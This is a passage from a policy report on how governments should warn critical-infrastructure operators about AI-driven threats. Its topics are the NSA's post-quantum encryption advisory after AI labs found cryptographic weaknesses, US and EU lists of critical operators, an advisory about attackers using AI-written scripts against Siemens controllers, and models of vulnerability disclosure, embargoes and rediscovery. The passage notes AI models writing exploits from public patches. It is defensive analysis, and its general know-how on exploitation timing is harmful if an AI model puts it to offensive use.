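| US companies in critical sectors | No "immediate and widespread threat", but upgrade "expeditiously" | No new date in the agencies' general advice |
| British organisations | Take urgent action | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, as before |
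| British public | No need to worry about bank accounts; automatic updates will bring the new encryption | None |

There are good reasons to treat the networks differently. An intercepted military message may still be worth reading in ten years, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Hurst (2026) adds in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that a military command system's equipment may have to keep running for decades.

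But the same is true of some civilian operators. A power company may run its equipment for decades, and a hospital's records stay private for a patient's lifetime. The NSA recognised that critical infrastructure depends on cryptography too. Its press release switched between "NSS owners and operators", meaning those of national security systems, and "organizations", so it was unclear whether "organizations must prioritize the transition" applied to a gas company, for example.

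Most of the instructions would suit any large operator. The NSA's advisory has six steps, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). An organisation should first list where it uses public-key algorithms and digital signatures, including the signatures that protect firmware. It should then assess the risk and decide what to replace first. The NSA emphasised devices that cannot be updated later, and told buyers to require the new algorithms in their contracts. It also asked for "cryptographic agility", or leaving enough processing power and memory in a system to change algorithms again.

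The advisory also told readers to find and remove several methods that are not currently approved for national security systems. Some of them are common in secure websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened these methods. For systems that cannot switch yet, the agency suggested temporarily using larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

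The reassurances differed too. Whitehouse said there was "no immediate threat". Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that there was no immediate threat "to the public". The US agencies ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which, read literally, does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. The drafters may not have intended this distinction, but it would matter to a telephone company that foreign spies regularly attack, because it could be one of those targets.

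### What the agencies left out, and how experts filled the gap

The agencies did not say which algorithms were affected, how much an attack would cost, or whether it needed a quantum computer. They did not name the companies until after the companies had identified themselves. Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms and said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". Specialists spent the evening of December 2 looking for clues in the wording.

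In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) complained that the advisory was hard to interpret. Valsorda noticed that the NSA wanted operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 and Curve25519, but still tolerated RSA and a larger curve, P-384, for some purposes. Valsorda concluded that the smaller curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and P-384 might be adequate for a while. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no great advance in building quantum computers.

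Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgment but was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would have included the same preferences with or without a new attack. Hurst wrote that the public wording "doesn't tell us which of us is right".

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave broader advice, covering "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". That includes most of the public-key cryptography that the new standards are meant to replace. Press reports described a narrower scope. According to Faisal, the unpublished work had not broken RSA-2048, a version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

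Operators will plan differently depending on which reading they accept. Those who agree with Valsorda will replace the small curves first and RSA later. Those who agree with Prince have no reason to start with either, and those who agree with Hurst cannot use the advisory to decide which to replace first.

### Whether anyone briefed banks, telecoms or utilities in private

Prince wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but did not say who had briefed Cloudflare or when. VandeHei, Matishak and Martin, and TechSpot mention no private briefing of a bank, telephone company or utility before December 2. ONCD, NSA, and CISA wrote that the administration was "substantially increasing its engagement" with leading companies in communications, finance, energy and health care. That could include confidential briefings, but the statement does not show that any had taken place.

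Telling Cloudflare early made sense because a company that handles encrypted connections for many websites can change the encryption for all of them, and their owners may have to do very little. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and install automatic updates will get the improvement without further effort. Anthropic gave Mythos first to the makers of shared software for the same reason.

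This approach works less well outside the web. Cloudflare cannot replace the signature check inside a water pump's controller or an old piece of hospital equipment. The manufacturers of such devices, and the operators who have the most of them, would be the obvious ones to brief next. Operators who were not briefed privately had to rely on the public statements or the press.

### Headlines, calls for calm and the markets

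Some press reports were more definite than the agencies. Futurism's headline for *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) added that the agency "Tells Everyone to Drop Compromised Systems". The NSA had said only that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems, and had addressed its urgent advice to the owners and suppliers of national security networks. Tangermann acknowledged in the article that no AI company had announced such a breakthrough.

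On December 3, ABC News published one article with a plain headline, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), and another with a more alarming one, *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). The second headline quoted Prince, not an official. It left out that Prince had also written "We're not doomed" and said there was time before any techniques came out.

Even careful reporting could go beyond the official wording. In the trade press, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. Yet the article opened by saying the government had warned that AI models were getting closer to cracking it. The joint statement had been vaguer, referring to "real implications" for digital security. Reporters have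 to explain what a warning means, and when officials leave that open, reporters will supply their own interpretation.

Some experts worried more about what would come next. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Wall Street Journal that "this particular paper" might not matter much in practice but could be "a harbinger of things to come". *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) presented the companies' statement of December 5, which had taken three days to arrive, as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

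Investors quickly bid up shares in security companies, and Cloudflare's rose by more than 10%. Anthropic, which had gone public weeks before, gained more than 5% in early trading on December 3 and passed its previous high of $111, Tangermann reports. Both companies had urged the world to take the danger seriously. Their gains do not make the warnings false, and British officials had confirmed the discovery, but a sceptical finance director might hesitate to approve a large budget on the companies' word alone.

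Faisal writes that the week's warnings rattled cryptocurrency markets. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove who owns a coin, so a weakness there could let a thief spend other people's money. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoin to more secure addresses hours after the US warning. The timing suggests that the warning may have prompted the transfers, though outsiders cannot know the owners' reasons. If so, it worked as intended for at least a few people who could move their assets in minutes. A bank or power company cannot respond that quickly. Whether such publicity causes wider panic is a question for the research on earlier alarms.

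### Should the warning have named the algorithms?

A warning that names an algorithm helps attackers as well as operators. Breaking a cryptographic method takes long and uncertain mathematical work, and a team that knows where a weakness lies can focus on it. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". A foreign intelligence agency would also learn which of its recordings of encrypted traffic were worth keeping.

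With an ordinary software flaw, the maker can prepare a patch in secret and publish the details once customers have had time to install it. The weaknesses in encryption will take years to repair, and the details would stay dangerous until then.

Hurst gives another reason not to worry about the missing names. Whichever reading of the advisory is right, operators should speed up the migration they have already planned and make sure they can change algorithms again without an outage. Waiting to learn the name before starting an inventory wastes time.

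That is true of the inventory but less true of the work that follows, because few operators can replace everything at once. A water utility might have elliptic-curve signatures on its pump controllers and RSA on the connections its engineers use from home. If the curves are weak, the controllers should come first, even though they may need new hardware. If RSA is weak, the remote connections should come first, and a software update may be enough. A utility that doesn't know which is weak will be tempted to do the cheaper job first, which may be the wrong one.

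The vague wording also hid less from attackers than from operators. Valsorda published a shortlist of likely algorithms the day the advisory came out. Mathematicians working for a foreign government can interpret the same advisory, but a small utility has no cryptographer to do so. Hurst's doubts show that the shortlist could be wrong, so the secrecy still gave some protection, but less than if the agency had published no list of methods to remove.

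*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their own statement, which can be read as a polite answer to the reported request for a pause. Their case also supports the argument, because the two companies separately found weaknesses, although they have not said whether these were the same ones, and other laboratories may well follow.

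Goldwasser's argument does not require anyone to publish the attack, and the companies were right to withhold it. Knowing how the mathematics works would not help an operator defend itself. But officials could have described the severity without pointing to a target. Whitehouse did so in a sentence or two, saying that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and that the threat would remain "the domain of national security". A regional hospital whose most likely attackers are criminals can reasonably keep ransomware defences as its top priority, while a telephone company that carries government traffic should probably give encryption a higher priority.

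Deciding who should be told the names of the algorithms is harder. Officials could reasonably leave the names out of a press release but give them in confidence to the makers of long-lived equipment, who have to decide now what to build into next year's products. Telling more people would raise the risk of a leak, but those makers cannot set priorities from the public advice alone.

Operators also don't know when the details will come out. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, everyone who knows the secret works towards a set day for publishing them, but Anthropic and OpenAI announced no such day. They said they were bringing forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and that their critical systems would finish earlier. They are more attractive to spies than a water company is and have more engineers, so few operators could match that schedule. But the two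 companies know what the weakness is, so their deadline is the best public clue to how long they think it is safe to wait.

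## Which operators matter most, and which are most exposed?

Officials never fully explained how they picked the banks for the April meeting. Most formal government rankings of operators are based on consequence, meaning how much harm would follow if an operator failed. Some warnings are based instead on exposure, meaning whether an operator runs the affected product where an attacker can reach it. US agencies took that approach in August 2026, when they warned everyone who runs a common make of industrial controller. A big power company may rank high on both measures, but many operators rank high on only one.

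### Early lists of important sites

The US government began by listing physical sites. Under a 2003 strategy, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built a national database, which grew from 160 entries that year to 77,069 in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department's inspector general found that the entries included petting zoos and water parks, and that there was no assurance the database included the sites that mattered. Cities also counted assets differently. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations separately.

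In 2007 Congress required a second, classified list of sites whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the country. DHS judges each nomination by likely deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effect on national security. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries, with 88 in the top tier.

For its report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed people who worked with this list. Nine of 12 CISA officials and all ten outside stakeholders questioned its relevance and usefulness. The stakeholders named cyberattacks among their most common threats, but the list did not reflect cyberattacks. Since 2017, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates to the list in any one year. Some states said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system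 failed.

GAO interviewed only a small group, but the poor response from the states supports the interviewees' complaints. CISA later added cyber incidents to the scenarios states can use for nominations, and contacted states that had not replied. GAO accepted these changes, though they don't show that anyone now finds the list more useful.

A list of sites is also awkward to use for a capability warning, because officials have to warn an organisation. One company may own hundreds of small sites that would never qualify for the list individually.

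### Lists that could guide a warning

Most of the newer lists name organisations. The table compares three American lists with two sets of categories in European Union law.

| List | Who decides | Threshold | Does the operator know? | What listing brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9 list (US, 2013) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects | Yes, by confidential notice | Priority for security clearances, plus federal support |
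| Systemically important entities (US, 2024) | Director of CISA | Disruption could cause nationally significant, cascading harm | Unclear | Priority for information and federal resources; regulators may take it into account |
| National critical functions (US, 2019) | CISA | Disruption would have a debilitating effect on the country | The list names functions, not operators | Nothing directly |
| Essential and important entities (EU, NIS2 Directive) | EU law sets the rule; national authorities keep the lists | Mainly sector and size | Usually, because it has to register | Security duties, supervision and alerts |
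| Critical entities (EU, CER Directive) | National governments | An incident would significantly disrupt an essential service | Yes, within a month | Duties to prepare for disruption, plus government support |

**The section 9 list.** This list is named after section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013 and the Federal Register published as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013). It covers infrastructure where a cyber incident could plausibly cause a regional or national catastrophe for public health and safety, the economy or national security. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the agencies responsible for each sector, apply consistent criteria and update the list every year. Operators learn why they were listed and can ask the department to reconsider. They may have a motive to do so, because the order also directed regulators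 to consider the list when judging whether their cybersecurity rules were strong enough.

Clearances matter because officials can share classified warnings only with people who have them. Five years later, the listed operators still had trouble getting classified information. According to DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018), the department met with the operators to ask what would help, and its recommendations included better access to classified information and a dedicated office to support them. When agencies catalogued what they could do for these operators, many of the items were things the government already did for everyone, so being listed gave operators little that others lacked.

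**Systemically important entities.** In recommendations published by CISA (2023), the agency's outside advisers stressed the shortcomings of the section 9 process and wanted a new list to replace it. President Biden ordered one in April 2024 in the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, known as NSM-22 (Biden, 2024). He told CISA to identify organisations whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts". The memorandum covers storms and physical attacks as well as cyber incidents, and the word "cascading" emphasises operators whose failure would spread to others.

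The idea came partly from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to propose a national cyber strategy, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*. The list is secret, and NSM-22 has no explicit rule about telling the organisations on it. But under the memorandum, the new list counts as fulfilling the section 9 requirement, so the older duty to notify operators may still apply.

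Outsiders cannot tell whether CISA finished its list of systemically important entities, or whether anyone used it to choose who heard about Mythos or the encryption weaknesses. CISA had started work on the list by the time it published its page explaining NSM-22, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities*, agencies were then to submit draft plans for their sectors, which would inform a national risk assessment and eventually the list. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22, due within 180 days. GAO's Hinchman (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the administration had not publicly proposed or made any changes by May 2026.

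Keeping such a list current takes staff and regular contact with operators, and the government has cut back on both. Hinchman pointed out that the 2027 budget request would cut CISA's work with outside organisations by about 65%. In July 2026 DHS proposed a successor to the partnership arrangements it had ended the year before (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). In October, as it rebuilt after staff cuts, CISA adopted a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

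**National critical functions.** CISA took a different approach in 2019 by listing 55 functions the country needs, such as supplying water. It then set out to break each function down into systems and assets. Supplying water, for example, depends on public water systems, which depend on treatment plants. This method can reveal an easily overlooked operator that several important services need. CISA used it to study the effects of COVID-19.

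Most of the people GAO interviewed had not been involved with the framework, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals. Some could not tell where their own organisations fitted in. CISA replied that local operators were the least likely to know about a tool meant for analysing national risks. That is a fair defence, since officials can use the analysis even if some utilities haven't read it. But to send a warning, officials need to know which organisations are involved in each function and have current contact details for them. CISA reported in 2022 that it had drawn up profiles of the stakeholders involved in each function. In July 2025 GAO was still waiting for CISA to document the framework's goals and strategy.

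### How the European Union decides

The EU relies less on secret selection. Its NIS2 Directive of 2022 names the sectors it covers and applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in them. An organisation usually qualifies if it has at least 50 staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Large organisations in the most sensitive sectors, such as energy, health, banking and drinking water, generally count as "essential", and most of the others as "important". Governments can also include a small organisation if, for example, it is the country's only provider of a vital service.

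Both essential and important entities must manage their cyber risks and send authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Authorities can inspect essential entities routinely, but normally investigate important ones only after signs that they have broken the rules. National response teams must send alerts about threats and vulnerabilities to the organisations concerned.

NIS2 requires organisations to give the authorities their email addresses, telephone numbers and the ranges of internet addresses they use. A response team that learns of a dangerous flaw can look up exposed machines in its register and contact the owners, provided the records are current.

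The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) also dates from 2022 and deals mainly with non-cyber risks such as sabotage and natural disasters. Governments had until July 17, 2026 to identify critical entities in 11 sectors. They consider how many people use a service, which other sectors depend on it, how large an area an incident would affect and whether there are alternatives. Once notified, a critical entity has nine months to assess its own risks. It also counts as essential under NIS2, whatever its size.

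CER requires officials to judge each operator individually, while NIS2 mostly requires them to count staff and money. Counting is faster and easier to check, but it can miss a water company with 30 employees that supplies a major hospital. Under CER, a government can include that company if it knows about the connection.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On August 19, 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 industrial controllers. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) was addressed to all owners and operators of the devices, regardless of their size, and anyone could share it freely.

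The attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They looked for controllers that were reachable from the internet and out of date or poorly protected. The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies also told owners of other makes of controller to protect themselves.

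An operator could therefore tell whether the warning applied to it by checking whether it had these controllers and whether an outsider could reach them. It did not need to know whether the US government considered it important. The advice followed from the answers, and began with taking an inventory of the devices, installing security updates and removing the devices from the public internet.

It can be hard to tell which operators are most exposed. A contractor that maintains the equipment may have set up remote access, and the agencies cautioned that owners "may not realize" their systems are exposed. They asked operators who rely on contractors to forward the advisory to those contractors and request the fixes. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, read the advisory as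 an acknowledgement that most users of such controllers don't know they are exposed. The advisory gives no such proportion. But even if only some owners are unaware, sending the warning to owners alone will leave some controllers exposed.

Small operators already faced this threat. About two weeks earlier, according to Greig, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers and industrial controllers. The agencies did not say who was behind the Siemens activity.

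### Where the two rankings disagree

American water utilities show the disagreement most clearly. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, and 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). These roughly 40,000 small systems together serve only 7% of the population on community water, or fewer than 600 people each on average. Systems serving more than 10,000 people are less than a tenth of the total but supply 84% of the people on community water.

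Officials ranking water systems by the consequences of a failure would start with the largest, and US law also puts larger systems first. Systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and prepare emergency plans. Both steps are voluntary for smaller systems. Congress had sensible reasons for this distinction, since a failure at a large system would harm more people and large systems can better afford security specialists.

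A small utility with an exposed Siemens controller would come near the bottom of that ranking but near the top of one based on exposure. The order would normally be reversed for a large bank, which has far more to lose from a general improvement in AI hacking but probably has few industrial controllers to check.

AI gives governments more reason to warn small, low-ranked utilities, which can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. If attacking a water plant takes a team of specialists several months, they will probably choose an important one. An attacker who can quickly produce a working script may try it on every controller they can reach. The NSA and its partners wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time such scripts require.

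Not every small utility is a national priority. Water systems are mostly separate from one another, so a failure usually stays within one community, whereas an attack on electricity transmission could affect several states. Staff can also sometimes run a water system by hand. When an Iran-affiliated group hacked a Pennsylvania water system in November 2023, workers stopped pumping at one station and ran the system manually, according to Hinchman. Ranking operators one at a time misses the greater danger, which is that many small systems fail in the same week and all need the same few contractors to repair them.

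Some operators belong near the top of both rankings. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. It found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, which together supply about 26.6 million people. If officials have time to phone only a hundred utilities, these 97 would be good ones to call first. Officials could send a written warning to the other operators of exposed controllers the same day, because sending it to everybody takes little effort.

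### Suppliers and dependence between sectors

Neither ranking deals well with a company that thousands of operators rely on. The 2013 order barred the Secretary from putting any "commercial information technology products" or consumer technology services on the section 9 list. An official could list a power company but not the commercial software that it and its competitors all run. This is a serious gap for a capability warning, because an AI model that finds a flaw in common software endangers everyone who uses that software at once. Anthropic avoided the problem in April by giving Mythos to software makers first, but it chose to do so itself and did not need a government list.

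NSM-22's definition of systemically important entities has no similar ban, so CISA could include a cloud company that controls critical infrastructure. NIS2 explicitly covers cloud providers, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, so European authorities should already have contact details for many of the suppliers they would need to warn.

In the United States, cloud and space companies have argued for recognition as critical infrastructure in their own right, and there is now a similar campaign for AI. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, described a report in which the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that so many services rely on a few AI models that one attack could spread across several sectors. A new sector would get federal services such as help with incidents and tailored threat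 intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, thought the most advanced models would eventually get this status, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology, but he expected agencies to fight over who would lead it.

Designating a sector would not by itself show which operators depend on which supplier. A contractor with remote access to dozens of water plants might have only ten employees, so it could fall below every size threshold, and a search for exposed controllers would find the plants but not the contractor. Yet calling that contractor might protect more plants than writing to each plant.

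Dependence between sectors is just as easy to miss. Hospitals need water to care for patients, and power stations need it for steam and cooling. A water system with 3,000 customers ranks low by population, but it should rank much higher if one of those customers is a regional hospital. Under NSM-22, each sector's agency was to send CISA data on individual assets, which CISA would combine to find risks that cross sectors. That work depends on operators disclosing their suppliers and largest customers, and many have no legal duty to do so.

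Officials also have a reason to hesitate before building a national map of who depends on whom, since an attacker could use it to find a small contractor connected to many operators. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about water systems, warning that if they had to send their vulnerability assessments to a central body, the collection could itself become a target. Officials could reduce the risk by leaving most of the detail with each sector's agency and centrally collecting only the names and contact details of suppliers that come up repeatedly.

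## When does telling more people protect them, and when does it help attackers?

Most warnings carry some of the same risk as a central map of suppliers, because nobody can ensure that only honest people read them. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem since the early 2000s, mainly for ordinary software flaws. Officials can use their models to identify the facts that should determine how many operators to warn, but not to calculate an exact number.

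### What attackers and defenders learn

Many programmers have long held that secrecy does not make a system safe, since outsiders who can read the code will help to fix it. Armed forces, by contrast, hold that talking about defences helps the enemy. In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire called these the "open source" and "military" views and worked out what each assumes. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) summarises his analysis.

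Swire's model starts with how much a piece of information would help attackers and, separately, how much it would help defenders. The open-source rule is right when attackers would learn little and defenders a lot, and the military rule is right in the opposite case. If both would learn a lot, defenders should share the information within a trusted group. A patch is the exception, because every user needs it and no group that large could keep it secret. If neither would learn much, it hardly matters who has the information. The table applies this reasoning to the warnings of 2026.

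| Information | Gain to attackers | Gain to operators | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models can now break into company networks | Little | Some, mainly a reason to bring work forward | Publish it |
| Details of a flaw with no patch | A lot | Little for most, a lot for the few who can write a patch | Tell those few |
| A patch | A lot, because it reveals the flaw | A lot, if they install it quickly | Release it to everyone at once |
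| The mathematics of an attack on encryption | A lot | Almost none | Keep it secret |

Swire also explains why secrecy usually protects computers less well than it protects an army. A pit hidden under leaves catches the first intruder, but anyone who saw it happen will walk around it. Hiding a defence helps less when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned, and more when the defender can change the defence. An attacker on the internet can usually try again with little effort, and an AI agent makes each attempt easier still. Swire's model ranks these factors only as high or low, so it cannot settle a close case.

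A company may also have its own reasons to speak or keep quiet. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats the effect of disclosure on security as largely independent of its effect on the organisation. A software maker may want to hide an embarrassing flaw that its customers need to know about. An AI company may gain publicity from announcing a danger, as Anthropic's critics complained in April, even when the announcement also improves security.

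### How long the maker of a product should get

In the past, someone who reported a flaw to a software maker might wait indefinitely for a patch. Ozment (2005) recounts that frustration with these delays led people in the 1990s to set up public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where anyone could publish a flaw.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between withholding a vulnerability and publishing it immediately. The finder first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public once a fix exists or a deadline passes. Until then, those who know agree to keep it secret, which is called an embargo. The deadline is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US standards body NIST.

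*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a software flaw secret before publishing it, and a software maker that then decides when to release a patch. Working quickly costs the maker money, while its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks, so the maker tends to release the patch later than would be best for everyone. A shorter deadline makes delay more expensive for the maker, but publishing at once would be too soon because attackers would learn of the flaw before anyone had a patch.

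According to the same paper, the case for a shorter deadline is stronger when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature. But early disclosure can then increase the total damage, because users who cannot manage the workaround are exposed for longer. A large bank could probably manage it, but a small water utility probably could not.

A deadline works only if there is a maker to pressure, so it does little about a general improvement in AI hacking or about encryption that a whole industry has to replace.

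In the model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which includes software makers, users and a hacker, disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown ones with little effort. Otherwise, a published flaw saves the hacker a great deal of work, whereas a hacker who can search easily would soon have found a flaw anyway. AI is making the search easier, which is a reason to keep flaws secret for less time.

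### The two clocks

A flaw can stop being secret in two ways. Someone who knows about it may leak it, which becomes more likely as more people are told. Someone else may also find it independently, which is called rediscovery, and the chance of this grows the longer the flaw is kept secret.

Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking. The chance that all *n* recipients keep the secret is then 0.999^*n*, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 1% for 10 recipients, 5% for 50 and 63% for 1,000.

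Suppose also that the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month. Keeping the flaw secret for six months then carries a risk of 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, even if nobody leaks it. These figures are illustrative, and the true rate of rediscovery may be far lower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimated it at 5.7% a *year*. The table combines the risks of leaks and rediscovery over six months.

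| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Chance the secret gets out, at 5% rediscovery a month | Chance the secret gets out, at 5.7% rediscovery a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 27% | 4% |
| 50 | 5% | 30% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 73% | 64% |

At RAND's rate, going from 10 recipients to 50 doubles the risk, so officials have good reason to keep the group small. At 5% a month, the larger group adds little risk, because most of the danger comes from waiting for the repair. If the 40 extra recipients helped to finish the repair in five months instead of six, the total risk would fall from 27% to 26%. It is therefore worth telling an engineer who can speed up the repair, but not an executive who can't.

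The chance of a leak also rises more slowly as the group grows. The first ten recipients add one percentage point, but ten more added to a group of a thousand add less than 0.4, since the secret has probably already leaked. Telling a thousand organisations in confidence is therefore often the worst choice, because attackers will probably hear about the flaw and the tens of thousands of operators outside the group will not. If a thousand organisations need the information, officials may as well publish it.

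The example understates the risk of a leak from large groups because it gives each recipient the same chance of leaking however long the embargo lasts. If each recipient had a 0.1% chance of leaking every month, a group of 50 would have a 26% chance of a leak over six months, about the same as the risk of rediscovery. A recipient may also be a company where dozens of people read the message. In practice, a few careless recipients probably account for most of the risk, so who is in the group can matter more than its size.

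### What a patch changes

A leak does less harm when a patch is ready, because operators can respond the same day. A ready patch also makes silence harder to justify. But the patch itself gives attackers information, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what the maker changed.

AI has made that comparison much faster. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on browsers within hours. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each release came out. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, concluded that makers need to release their patches simultaneously. Bagnall was particularly worried about opportunistic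 attackers with little skill.

Schemes that give patches to members first protect those members in the meantime, but can also reveal the flaw to attackers. OpenUK describes one in which the company Chainguard delivers repaired software to members before public disclosure, and to its paying customers before everyone else. Someone could work out the flaw from any member's copy, so such a scheme needs either a small membership or a short head start.

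So far, publishing more flaws does not seem to have helped attackers much. Attacks on a flaw can multiply after its disclosure, but Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found no such surge from Project Glasswing. The large American companies with Mythos more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, mainly because a smaller share was already under attack at disclosure. The number that attackers exploited did not change. Anthropic had not picked these companies at random, and Mosk could not see whether customers installed the patches. Still, the companies took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, which suggests that it works well for the same company to find and fix them.

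Lbath and colleagues did not find faster exploitation across the industry either. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay before listing had stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. They caution that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways that don't appear in the records.

Some advice protects operators without describing a flaw. An operator that tests its backups, takes an old controller off the internet or lists the encryption it uses is safer against many attacks, and an attacker who reads the same advice gains almost nothing. Because this advice contains no secret that could leak, officials can send it to every operator on the first day and share the technical details of a flaw only with the people writing the patch.

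### How often other people find the same flaw

Whether anyone should look for flaws at all depends partly on rediscovery, meaning how often different people find the same flaw. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, pointed out that if flaws are so plentiful that rediscovery is rare, publishing one gives attackers something new to use and removes little from their supply. If rediscovery is common, fixing a flaw takes it away from attackers who already have it or soon would.

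The two best-known estimates appeared in 2017. A private group gave Ablon and Bogart unusual access to about 200 flaws it had kept secret, along with the tools to exploit them. They counted how many of the flaws later became public. CyberScoop reports that 0.87% had done so after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for duplicates in records of flaws reported to software makers, and found that 12.7% of the flaws had more than one discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for its Android phone software in 2016 and 2017. For both, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

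The gap between the studies is smaller than it looks, because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among people who report flaws, many of whom search the same popular products for rewards. The flaws in the RAND study belonged to specialists who wanted them to last and would have had little use for obvious ones. When the two teams presented their work together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon also noted that changing the time interval can significantly change the rate.

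RAND's figure also leaves out rediscoveries that never became public. A foreign intelligence agency that found one of the flaws, for example, would also have kept it secret. Hanno Böck, a security journalist, argued that nobody could calculate the true rate without knowing every flaw other groups had found. He is right, so 5.7% is better read as a minimum.

The timing of rediscovery weakens the case for long embargoes, but it also complicates the two-clock example. If most duplicate discoveries come in the first month, the risk does not build up at a steady 5%. A flaw that has stayed secret for a year may be obscure enough to stay secret for several more. New tools can make rediscovery more likely again, though, because they give everyone a reason to go back and search old code.

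### Whether AI has made rediscovery more common

People who maintain widely used software think AI has made newly found flaws harder to keep secret. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now tells anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI to treat it as public. The kernel's security team has seen several researchers find the same flaw at once, "often on the same day". Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Bagnall estimated that Samba receives more than one report of "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws. According to Coopersmith (2026), in the same discussion, the maintainers of several programs that run the internet's address system seem to have reached a similar view.

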